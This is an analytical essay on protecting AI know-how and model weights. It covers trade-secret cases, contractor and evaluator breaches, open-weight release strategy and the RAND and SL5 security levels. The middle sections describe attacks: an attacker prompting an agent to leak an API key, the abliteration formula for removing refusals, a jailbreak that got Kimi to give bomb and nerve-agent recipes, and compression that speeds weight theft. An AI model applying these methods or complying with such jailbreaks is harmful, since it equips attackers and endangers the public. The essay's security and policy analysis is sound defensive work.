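Hiring also avoids Arrow's information paradox, because a firm that hires one of a method's inventors pays for future work and gets the knowledge along with it. The old employer receives nothing, and neither do the people who would be harmed if the knowledge turned out to be dangerous. Some of the knowledge may reach the new firm even earlier, in the interview, because interviewers naturally ask about past projects and a candidate who describes them in too much detail will probably make a better impression than one who won't discuss them.

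### Why know-how is hard to contain

A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and list everyone who can reach them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that it cannot confine its know-how in this way, because know-how sits on hard drives, in documents and chat tools, and in the memories of researchers, executives and many other staff. They list 44 ways an outsider might get hold of it. The experts they consulted worried most about talkative staff and thought that even amateurs could readily exploit such weaknesses. By contrast, stealing weights from a well-run server takes considerable skill.

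The RAND team mainly recommends compartmentalisation, which means telling each person only what they need to know, so that few people know a whole method and few machines store it. They think most developers could adopt the basic precautions quickly and with little disruption. Keeping know-how from the most capable states would be much harder. It would probably require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and conversations, and firms might not manage it without a government's help. The team also expects protecting know-how to disrupt work more than protecting weights does, because people pass on know-how by talking, and protecting it means restricting what they say.

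Competition for staff makes it harder for a developer to limit who knows its methods. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 people at a developer know a valuable method, that 10% of them leave each year, and that their replacements have to learn it. After three years 260 people know the method, and 60 of them work somewhere else. If better offers from rivals double the turnover, 320 people know it and 120 work elsewhere. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Most of the leavers probably keep quiet about the details, and the method loses value as better ones replace it, but the firm can no longer monitor any of them. Insiders can also sell secrets directly, as Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, did when he sold his employer's hacking tools to a Russian broker.

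### Linwei Ding's start-up

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on Google's cloud service, and he continued for almost a year. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Google either did not notice the uploads while they were happening or did not stop them. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer, and less than two weeks later he resigned.

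According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than 2,000 pages on the design of Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that Google designed for these machines. He did not take model weights, but the pages would have helped someone build the kind of computer that developers use to train large models.

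Ding seems to have wanted to get rich and run his own firm. The Wire China (2026), whose reporter attended the trial, reports that he pitched Zhisuan in Beijing in November 2023 at an investor event held by the start-up programme MiraclePlus. That month he also circulated a document about Google's computing platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be in the office.

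His lawyers argued that many of the files were open to a large number of Google's employees and contractors, and that nobody had shown any commercial use of them, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Neither argument persuaded the jury. But if the lawyers were right about access, many other people could have copied the same files.

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Prosecutors cited his application to a Shanghai government talent programme, in which he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. They also said he intended to help two organisations that the Chinese government controls.

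In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files, knew or intended that China's government would benefit. The timing probably weakened the prosecution's case, since Ding applied to the Shanghai programme in late 2023, months after the copying that the charges covered.

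The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The law allowed up to ten years on each count, but the standard range for his case was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Chhabria thought that range was too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

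The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage convictions reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. If the State Department is right, investors put money into a company whose main attraction was Google's know-how. Unless the appeals show otherwise, Ding looks much more like an entrepreneur who used China's national ambitions as a selling point than like a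 government agent.

### xAI, its former engineer and OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. The FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, according to the lawyer Sarah Tishler's analysis in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Li denies wrongdoing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

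Within days, Judge Rita Lin issued the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, he could not do any generative AI work for a competitor or discuss the subject with a competitor's staff, suppliers or customers. His lawyer objected that parts of the order might make him incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

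The order also forbade Li to use xAI's confidential information. Nobody can check what an engineer remembers while he works, so this ban is harder to enforce than the deletion of files, which an examiner can confirm. Once xAI had confirmed the deletion, Li would have been free to join a competitor while still remembering the information.

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI as well, pointing to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did but not what OpenAI did. She gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint but denied its request for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

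On 15 June Lin dismissed the amended complaint for good. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she ruled that asking candidates about their past work is routine in hiring, and that employers could otherwise face a lawsuit whenever they asked. This seems right, though it also protects interviewers who listen while a candidate reveals more than they should.

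Some American courts let a company argue that a former employee in a similar new job will inevitably use its secrets. Tishler explains that California's courts reject this theory, because it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a ban on working for competitors, which California does not allow. xAI therefore had to show that OpenAI itself had obtained or used its secrets, or had prompted the theft. xAI's quick win against Li made that harder, because Li never started at OpenAI and xAI had no basis for arguing that OpenAI had used anything he took.

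Proving use would have been difficult even if he had started. In a 2019 case, the self-driving car developer WeRide accused former executives of taking its code to a new competitor, AllRide. Only ten weeks after an executive's last day at WeRide, AllRide demonstrated driving abilities that WeRide's expert said it could not have developed so quickly without WeRide's code. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide. The judge accepted this indirect evidence and granted a preliminary injunction. Tishler doubts that such evidence will be as easy to interpret in AI cases, because every developer keeps releasing models with new abilities, and even the people who build a model often can't explain where an ability came from.

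In California, where several leading developers are based, the law allows quick action against a person who takes files. It is seldom applied to the company that benefits from those files, and it does very little to stop people from taking what they know to a new employer.

### Contractors and evaluators

Developers also give contractors access so they can label data, write training examples or test models. Contracting out this work is often quicker than hiring for it. By Gordon and Loeb's reasoning, though, a contractor will protect a developer's secrets only as far as its own potential losses justify, and it may stand to lose little more than one contract. A contractor may also serve several competing developers, as Mercor did, so one breach can expose secrets from all of them.

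The outsiders who reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 seem to have relied on weaknesses at other firms. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on AI companies' defences, they got in through access Anthropic had given to a contractor. They also had details taken from Mercor. Either weakness alone might not have been enough, and Anthropic could not itself have fixed the one at Mercor. This account rests on press reports, so Anthropic may know facts that would change it.

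METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has given a much fuller description of a theft from its own account with a model developer (METR, 2026). In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server that held an API key, a code that lets software use a model and charges the key's owner. Visitors to the server were supposed to need a Google login, but the researcher had built the app with AI, and a fault in it turned off the login without warning.

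METR suspects that the attacker was searching lists of newly registered websites for this kind of mistake. The attacker prompted one of the agents to reveal the key, then used it for three weeks to consume about $600,000 worth of credits.

METR was slow to notice the theft because its tests normally use enormous amounts of computing and produce many puzzling error messages. Donating credits is a sensible way to support independent testing, but because the developer had donated these, METR received no bill, which would have been the most obvious warning. There was also no way to put a spending limit on the key.

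The key worked only for models that were already public. METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards, as well as some information about how developers design and train their systems. It protects these more strictly, and the researcher had no access to them.

In May, attackers probed METR's public systems, apparently seeking money and perhaps access to the best models. They used AI agents to look for flaws, tried passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a database open to outside queries. The database should have held data only from public models but also held some from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point but, as far as METR can tell, missed the flaw.

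METR says no sensitive information got out in either incident. This is its own assessment, but an outside security firm checked its findings about the March theft, and an organisation trying to look good would be unlikely to publish the rest of its account. METR has since hired a head of security. Its lapses came from ordinary haste and experimentation at a small organisation that holds secrets belonging to several very rich organisations. They can't be explained by a rush for customers, because METR doesn't sell products.

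### What secrecy would cost

Outside evaluators need access to unreleased models, and to models without safeguards, to find out how dangerous a model could be before the public gets it. A developer could prevent leaks from evaluators by admitting none, but the public would then have to take the developer's word about the danger. Much stricter rules about what former staff may discuss could also leave the public less informed. Under such rules, Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work at Anthropic, might have had less to say about how well AI companies protect their weights.

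Job changes also spread useful ideas. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, argued in the 1990s that Silicon Valley outgrew the technology cluster around Boston partly because its engineers moved between firms and talked freely. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson later attributed this movement to California's refusal to enforce noncompete agreements. The two regions differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove these explanations, and sharing that helps an industry grow also helps dangerous methods spread. But job changes spread better ways of testing models for dangerous behaviour as well as cheaper ways of training them.

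Compartmentalizing information could hamper safety research. A researcher investigating why a model deceives its users may need to know what data it was trained on, how it was rewarded and what other teams have seen. Keeping these facts separate would make them harder to steal, but staff might take longer to find the fault. The essay that describes the Mythos incident calls for much stronger security, but warns that proposals that ignore the burden on staff will only lead to more inertia. It advises companies to ask employees what security measures they could work with.

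Some precautions would hardly hinder legitimate work or job changes. People can change jobs without taking 2,000 pages of a former employer's documents, and METR's researchers can do their work without leaving keys on personal servers. Controls on copying files would have made Ding's theft harder without stopping any honest engineer from changing jobs.

An idea short enough to remember is harder to protect, because the only sure way is to tell fewer people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights to restrict in this way. A firm will tend to choose the ones it would lose most by sharing. It would probably guard a training trick that saves it $100m in computing before a cheap way of making a finished model more capable, although the second is the one a criminal group could use on an open-weight model.

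## Publishing weights as a business strategy

A criminal group can improve an open-weight model only because a developer has published one. Publishing gives away a file that cost millions of dollars to make and lets competitors host the model themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their best models closed. The companies that publish weights tend to earn their money from something other than selling access to models, or have trouble selling that access.

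### Why firms give models away

Nvidia publishes a family of models called Nemotron because it expects to sell more chips when more people work on AI. It helped DeepSeek for much the same reason. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president who helps run Nemotron, says in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro* that "this is actually a business decision." Nvidia trains the models partly because it has to know which calculations future models will need before it designs a chip, and its customers keep most of what they learn to themselves.

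Nvidia used the same approach with CUDA, its system for programming its chips. In 2006 Nvidia's chief scientist visited Berkeley, where Catanzaro was a graduate student, and suggested he try it. Catanzaro rewrote one piece of his work in about 15 minutes, found that it ran about 200 times faster than his ordinary code, and dropped the rival kind of chip. "We are very self-interested in staying engaged with the community," he says now. Bill Wong of Info-Tech Research Group told The Daily Upside that free models may also leave customers with more to spend on hardware.

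Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, earns money from its open Qwen models "because people are training, developing and running inference for their models on our infrastructure", its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2026, according to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026). Inference means running a finished model. Tsai thought firms that only make models would find it much harder to profit from open ones. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the September quarter of 2025, but that figure doesn't show how much Qwen contributed, and customers can also run Qwen on Amazon's machines.

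Fortune (2026) reports that developers have built more than 300,000 models from Qwen, by Alibaba's count, and that Qwen has more downloads than the models from Google and Meta, which had 418 million and 227 million in 2026. But since September 2025, Alibaba has kept its most capable models closed and published others in "developer-friendly sizes", according to AI Central.

Meta has less to lose from cheap AI than its competitors. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in 2024 that releasing its Llama models "doesn't undercut our revenue" because Meta didn't depend on selling access to them (Fortune, 2025). A free model that is good enough for many tasks limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge for theirs. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which builds products on other firms' models, expects open Chinese models to "apply some price pressure" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies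 say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues for publishing weights by objecting to "an extreme concentration of power" over AI. He may well believe this, but Meta's commitment to publishing has varied with its competitive position. It mixed open and closed releases for about a year, then announced a return to open weights in August 2026, after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

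Z.ai has trouble selling API access abroad. Zixuan Li, its director of product, explains in ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook* that a Chinese company has to be open because "people will not use your API to try your models". American customers want their data to stay in the United States. If Z.ai publishes the weights, these customers can run the model on their own chips or through an American host.

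Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but decided to publish weights after R1 made DeepSeek famous. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," Li says. Charging for an open model is difficult because customers ask why they should pay Z.ai for something they can run themselves. Z.ai tries to offer faster service and sells programmers a subscription.

Distrust of hosted Chinese services therefore encourages Chinese developers to publish their weights, the only form of release that nobody can reverse. None of these four motives gives a firm a reason to count the harm a published model might do to outsiders. A firm may still hold back its best model to protect its own sales, as Alibaba does. But if several firms have models of similar ability, the one with the most to gain from publishing can make that ability public even if the others hold back, which is a commercial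 form of the unilateralist's curse.

### What publication changes

A developer that publishes weights gives up the control it would have over a hosted model. It can still publish a safer version later, but it can't make anyone switch.

Running a large model no longer requires a data centre. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published on 15 October 2026, has 816 billion weights and can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The computers are expensive, but a small group that owns them can run the model without a cloud company that could notice the group or receive a court order.

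Removing a model's safeguards costs very little. Researchers reversed the safety training of Llama 2 for less than $200. They did this by fine-tuning, but a newer method called abliteration needs no further training. Someone gives the model a set of requests that it refuses and a set that it answers, and records the numbers it computes internally for each. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction, r, that is closely tied to refusing. The person then edits every block of weights W that adds to the model's internal state, replacing it with

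W − r(rᵀW)

where r has length 1. This subtracts whatever part of the block's output points along r. The model can then hardly represent the signal to refuse, while most of its other abilities survive.

Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the word "abliterated", according to CBS News. Many are probably variants of the same few originals. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

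A Mindgard researcher got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to give bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents within a week, without editing its weights, by telling it that it was running in a test environment. CBS News does not report whether the recipes would have worked, and Mindgard sells protection against such attacks. People also trick closed models this way, but the providers of those models can find out and respond. Moonshot had not replied to Mindgard's warning, and it could not have changed the copies people already had.

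Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that harmless-looking fine-tuning can do this and that standard tests often miss it. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records might never learn that the model had become easier to misuse.

Abliteration can only unlock knowledge already in a model. Developers could therefore make open models safer by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the published weights, if they found a reliable way. Anthropic and the firm AE Studio have been working on training methods that might help.

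### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known example of military use of an open model is ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built it from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 records of military dialogue to improve its answers to military questions, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulated training and command decisions. Researchers at a Chinese state aircraft maker had also used Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare.

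Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to stop users it had never dealt with and whose computers it could not see. Licences are easier to enforce against businesses. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that the model's terms require companies with more than $20m in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement before selling access to it. Meta can sue a cloud company that ignores this requirement. So a publisher can keep some control over who profits from its model, but almost none over who misuses it.

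The ChatBIT researchers' work shows that military scientists found Llama worth adapting, but not that any military unit relied on the result. A hundred thousand dialogues can teach a model military vocabulary and a suitable way of answering, but they are tiny compared with Llama 2's original training data, and the original model was far from the best available in 2024. The researchers could probably have started from a Chinese model instead, so Llama may have saved them only some time.

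NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report on open weights, lists more serious possibilities, including target recognition and drone swarms, but says that how much open models add to military research "is unknown". The agency also mentions hackers linked to foreign states who used OpenAI's closed models, which suggests that such groups don't always choose open ones. However, OpenAI disrupted their work, which it could not have done if they had been running the model themselves.

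### The July 2026 letter

By 2026 American officials were also worried about American companies using Chinese open models. After Moonshot published Kimi K3, parts of the Trump administration considered restricting such use. A group of firms replied on 24 July with a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. It had 77 signatories within three days, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic did not.

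The signatories say that open weights help defenders, who need models as capable as the attackers', and let many more researchers examine a model and develop safeguards for it. Customers can also keep their data and switch suppliers, and the country avoids relying on a few closed models that could all fail. The signatories admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but argue that closed models can be breached or misused too.

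Hugging Face's experience supports the argument about defence. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, Z.ai's open model, when a closed model's guardrails blocked its investigation of the OpenAI break-in. A closed provider could have avoided the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. But the provider then decides who counts as a defender, and a small company may not know it needs approval until after an attack.

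Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said Anthropic had never sought a ban. He said a ban on American businesses would do little to stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. But he rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he said, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

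Amodei's objection seems right for biology but weaker for software, where a defender who finds a flaw first can often fix it within days, though the fix helps only if people install it promptly. The signatories are right that many people can study an open model, but what those people learn improves later models and doesn't repair the copies attackers already have.

Both sides also have money at stake. Forlini argues that developers of open models could become more important customers for Nvidia as OpenAI and Anthropic build their own chips, and that companies like Replit want cheap models they can adapt. OpenAI may mainly fear that officials will decide which models it can release. It had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, shortly after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

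Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free models undercut its prices. The White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei acknowledges that banning open-weight models would have shielded American AI companies from competition, so his opposition to a ban counts against the accusation. The measures he supports, including tighter chip controls and action against distillation, would still hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

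### Staged release

Instead of publishing a model at once or never, a developer can release it in stages, moving to the next stage only when tests show that the model is safe enough. OpenAI tried a form of this in 2019, when it published larger and larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months. Özcan and colleagues propose a more formal system, in which a model's demonstrated safety determines how open it becomes. A developer might first offer a hosted version and study how people misuse it, then let outside experts test it, and publish the weights last.

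The hosted stage can't reveal everything, because its users still face the safeguards that people will later remove. The developer should therefore also test a copy with its refusals removed, since criminals will have that version. If outside testers receive the weights in the middle stage, the weights could leak, as LLaMA's did. Letting testers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers would be safer, though it would give them less freedom to investigate.

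Meta's latest release shows what safety precautions a company will take voluntarily. In August it announced plans to open Muse Spark, until then a closed model, and it published weights two months later. In between, it gave the open version extra safety training and checked it against the company's own release criteria, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*. Abliteration tries to undo this kind of training, so the criteria matter more, and Meta both wrote them and judged whether the model had met them. Özcan and colleagues complained in 2025 that Meta had published an earlier series of models without any public assessment against its safety framework.

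Most of the burden of staged release would fall on the developer, which would have to do more testing and would lose time. Suppose a model would be the best open one for six months before a competitor overtook it. If only its developer delayed release by two months, it would lose a third of that lead and some of its potential users. If every competitor had to wait two months, their order would stay the same, and the main drawback would be that users got each model later. Developers therefore have a good reason to prefer a common rule to voluntary restraint. Without a common rule, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

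A rule that applied to every developer would be hardest on small ones, because a thorough test costs about the same whether the firm is worth $200m or $1tn. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, so only a few firms would pay, and most of them could afford it. Taxpayers would also pay, because Özcan and colleagues want public safety institutes to assess models and governments to prepare for misuse. Defenders and researchers would wait longer for the models they need. Amodei thinks testing would work only if it were global and included China. Otherwise, American developers would face delays while a Chinese developer published a similar model.

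## Security measures inside firms and what they cost

A developer that keeps a model's weights closed still has to protect them from theft. The usual scale for judging that protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, estimates which attackers could manage each one, and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop.

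| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Typical measures that the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Login with more than a password, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by several people; two independent layers of defence |
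| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; decryption only inside sealed hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

A firm can't make up for weak defences against one kind of attack by spending more to defend against another. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, and strong passwords don't protect against it.

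The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Whether a firm has reached SL4 or SL5 is therefore partly a matter of opinion, more so than whether it has reached SL2.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for know-how, with the same five kinds of attacker. Its insight security levels run from ISL1 to ISL5. ISL1 and ISL2 consist of good practice that most leading developers may already follow. At ISL3 a firm formally sorts its information by sensitivity, divides its internal network into sections, checks its suppliers and runs a programme to spot insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 add shielded buildings and restrictions on staff that a firm might not manage without government help.

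A firm can protect its model weights and its know-how at different security levels. If it thinks thieves mainly want the weights, it might protect them at level 4 and its know-how only at level 2. Protecting the know-how more than the weights makes less sense, because a thief who gets the weights can work out some of the methods from them.

### A plan for the top level

RAND judged in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes engineers from AI developers and data-centre companies, published a first draft of rules for SL5. The think tank behind the effort, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), also promises a roadmap for reaching SL5 in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

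*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1bn and a state's infrastructure. The main defence is to develop, train and run a firm's most dangerous models on a network that is entirely cut off from the outside world. Inside that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", which are separate groups of machines, each within one building, and are different from the hardware enclaves inside chips. Only software that the firm has tested and signed can run there, so researchers can't try out new code on the weights.

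The buildings would follow American intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. Such a room has soundproof walls with no gaps, shielding against escaping radio signals, and pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Windows, phones, wireless devices and video calls are banned. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. The firm would sort its staff into five grades by how close they come to the weights, and recheck the top grade every 13 months.

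Firms can't add most of this quickly. Builders have to put the shielding into the walls during construction. Chipmakers take years to develop new security features, so a developer has to request them while the chip is still being planned. The Task Force wants firms to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to AI Lab Watch, a blog that monitors developers' safety practices, conversations with security specialists suggest that reaching SL5 in less than about two years without prior preparation would be prohibitively expensive.

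Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government records, or whether any long-distance link can withstand the attackers they have in mind. Under their rules, weight enclaves in different places can't connect directly, and large transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Training a single model across several sites might then be impossible, or might depend on daily deliveries of drives. Their draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, which looks like a weak point because the chief works for people who may want a building open by a certain date.

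### Copies, people and sealed hardware

Model weights are easier to guard when there are fewer copies. RAND calls gathering all the copies onto a small number of monitored systems a precondition for many other controls. But selling a model and training it both tend to create more copies. During a long training run, a developer regularly saves the unfinished model as a checkpoint so that training can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and that existing data centre standards don't protect checkpoints well enough.

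RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to perhaps a few dozen, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. To illustrate with invented figures, if each person with access had a one in 1,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 39% with 500 people and 3% with 30.

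A firm can get part of this benefit while still letting hundreds of researchers use the model. It can give them a program that runs experiments on the model and returns the results but has no command for copying the weights. The researchers lose some freedom to examine the model's internals, which will bother those who study how models work more than those who only need its outputs.

Requiring two people to approve access makes it harder for a single insider to act alone. The firm can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that both people are needed to unlock the weights. Thiergart and colleagues think two-person approval is particularly important because private vetting is weak. In October 2024 Anthropic set out plans to end standing access to its weights. Staff would get temporary access after giving a reason, using a hardware key and obtaining a colleague's approval, according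 to Anthropic (2026). Such approval slows work, since an engineer whose training run fails overnight has to find a colleague who is awake. A colleague who approves requests all day may also stop reading them.

Neither rule helps if an attacker controls the computer that runs the model. Confidential computing is meant for that case. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form, and the AI chip contains a secret identity key installed at the factory. When the chip starts, it records which software it is running and signs the record with the identity key. A separate server checks the signature and the record, and if both are right, it sends the decryption key for the weights directly to the sealed part of the chip. The chip decrypts the weights there, so only encrypted data passes between the chip and the rest of the computer.

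RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, though in mid-2024 they did not think it ready for everyday use. It still has gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, some of the protections on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor, and makers of commercial chips don't promise that their hardware will resist physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several individually harmless operations into one that leaks data, so the chip would need to check the order of operations as well as the software. Among the priorities scored by the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted, putting confidential computing into practice came fourth in importance, and a purpose-built, tamper-proof module for weights came eighth.

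### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who can't carry a drive out of the building has to send the weights over a network, and a firm can slow this down by limiting outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attack can have sent out more than 10 gigabytes of weights. Anthropic already sets such limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

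A one-terabyte file takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The slower transfer gives the firm more time to notice the theft. If it has, say, a 5% chance of noticing on any given day, the thief has less than a 1% chance of staying hidden for 93 days.

However, the thief can compress the file first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) made a model 16 times smaller with little loss of quality. That would cut the 93 days to about 6 and raise the thief's chance of staying hidden to 74%. The firm would have to lower its cap to about 63 kilobits per second to restore the 93 days. Brown and colleagues tested a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, but they suspect that larger models compress even better, so a careful firm would set its cap lower still.

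A cap of 63 kilobits per second lets through about 1,300 words of plain text a second, enough for about 30 people to use the model at once if it writes 40 words a second for each. The firm could serve more by compressing the text, since ordinary language generally compresses better than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further and proposes that the most capable model should only answer short questions from a weaker model outside the protected area. The weaker model would then write the full reply.

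These numbers may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about caps. Some called caps an incredibly useful tool that need not hinder legitimate use, and others called them ineffective and very harmful to such use. A tight cap causes little trouble for a model that only a team of researchers uses, through text. A public service with a million simultaneous users would need nearly 2 gigabits per second, enough to send the model's entire uncompressed weight file in little more than an hour. Capping each server separately would help only against a thief who controlled few of the servers. Services that produce speech or video need much looser caps than those that produce text.

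Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap on outgoing data, so that an intruder who takes over the software can't lift it. They acknowledge that the method works only when the weights are much larger than the data the model needs to send out, and they haven't yet set any figures. A cap also doesn't protect know-how, because some ideas are short enough to pass on in a phone call.

### What developers have promised

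*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 12 developers had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, and that all but the South Korean company Naver had included the security of model weights. The policies contain much less information about which attackers a company can stop today.

Anthropic has probably given the most detail about its security. It began in 2023 with what its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes as an "if-then" rule, under which it would bring in stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft, if a model became dangerous enough. Anthropic says it has put in place the third of its own levels, ASL-3. This differs from RAND's SL3, which covers insiders. ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders, state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten other very capable groups.

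In May 2025, Anthropic widened the exception for insiders in its security standard, which had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor. AI Lab Watch considers it far from minor, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account can do whatever that employee can. It presumes that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the old standard in time. This motive is a guess, but the change did come just before the standard took effect.

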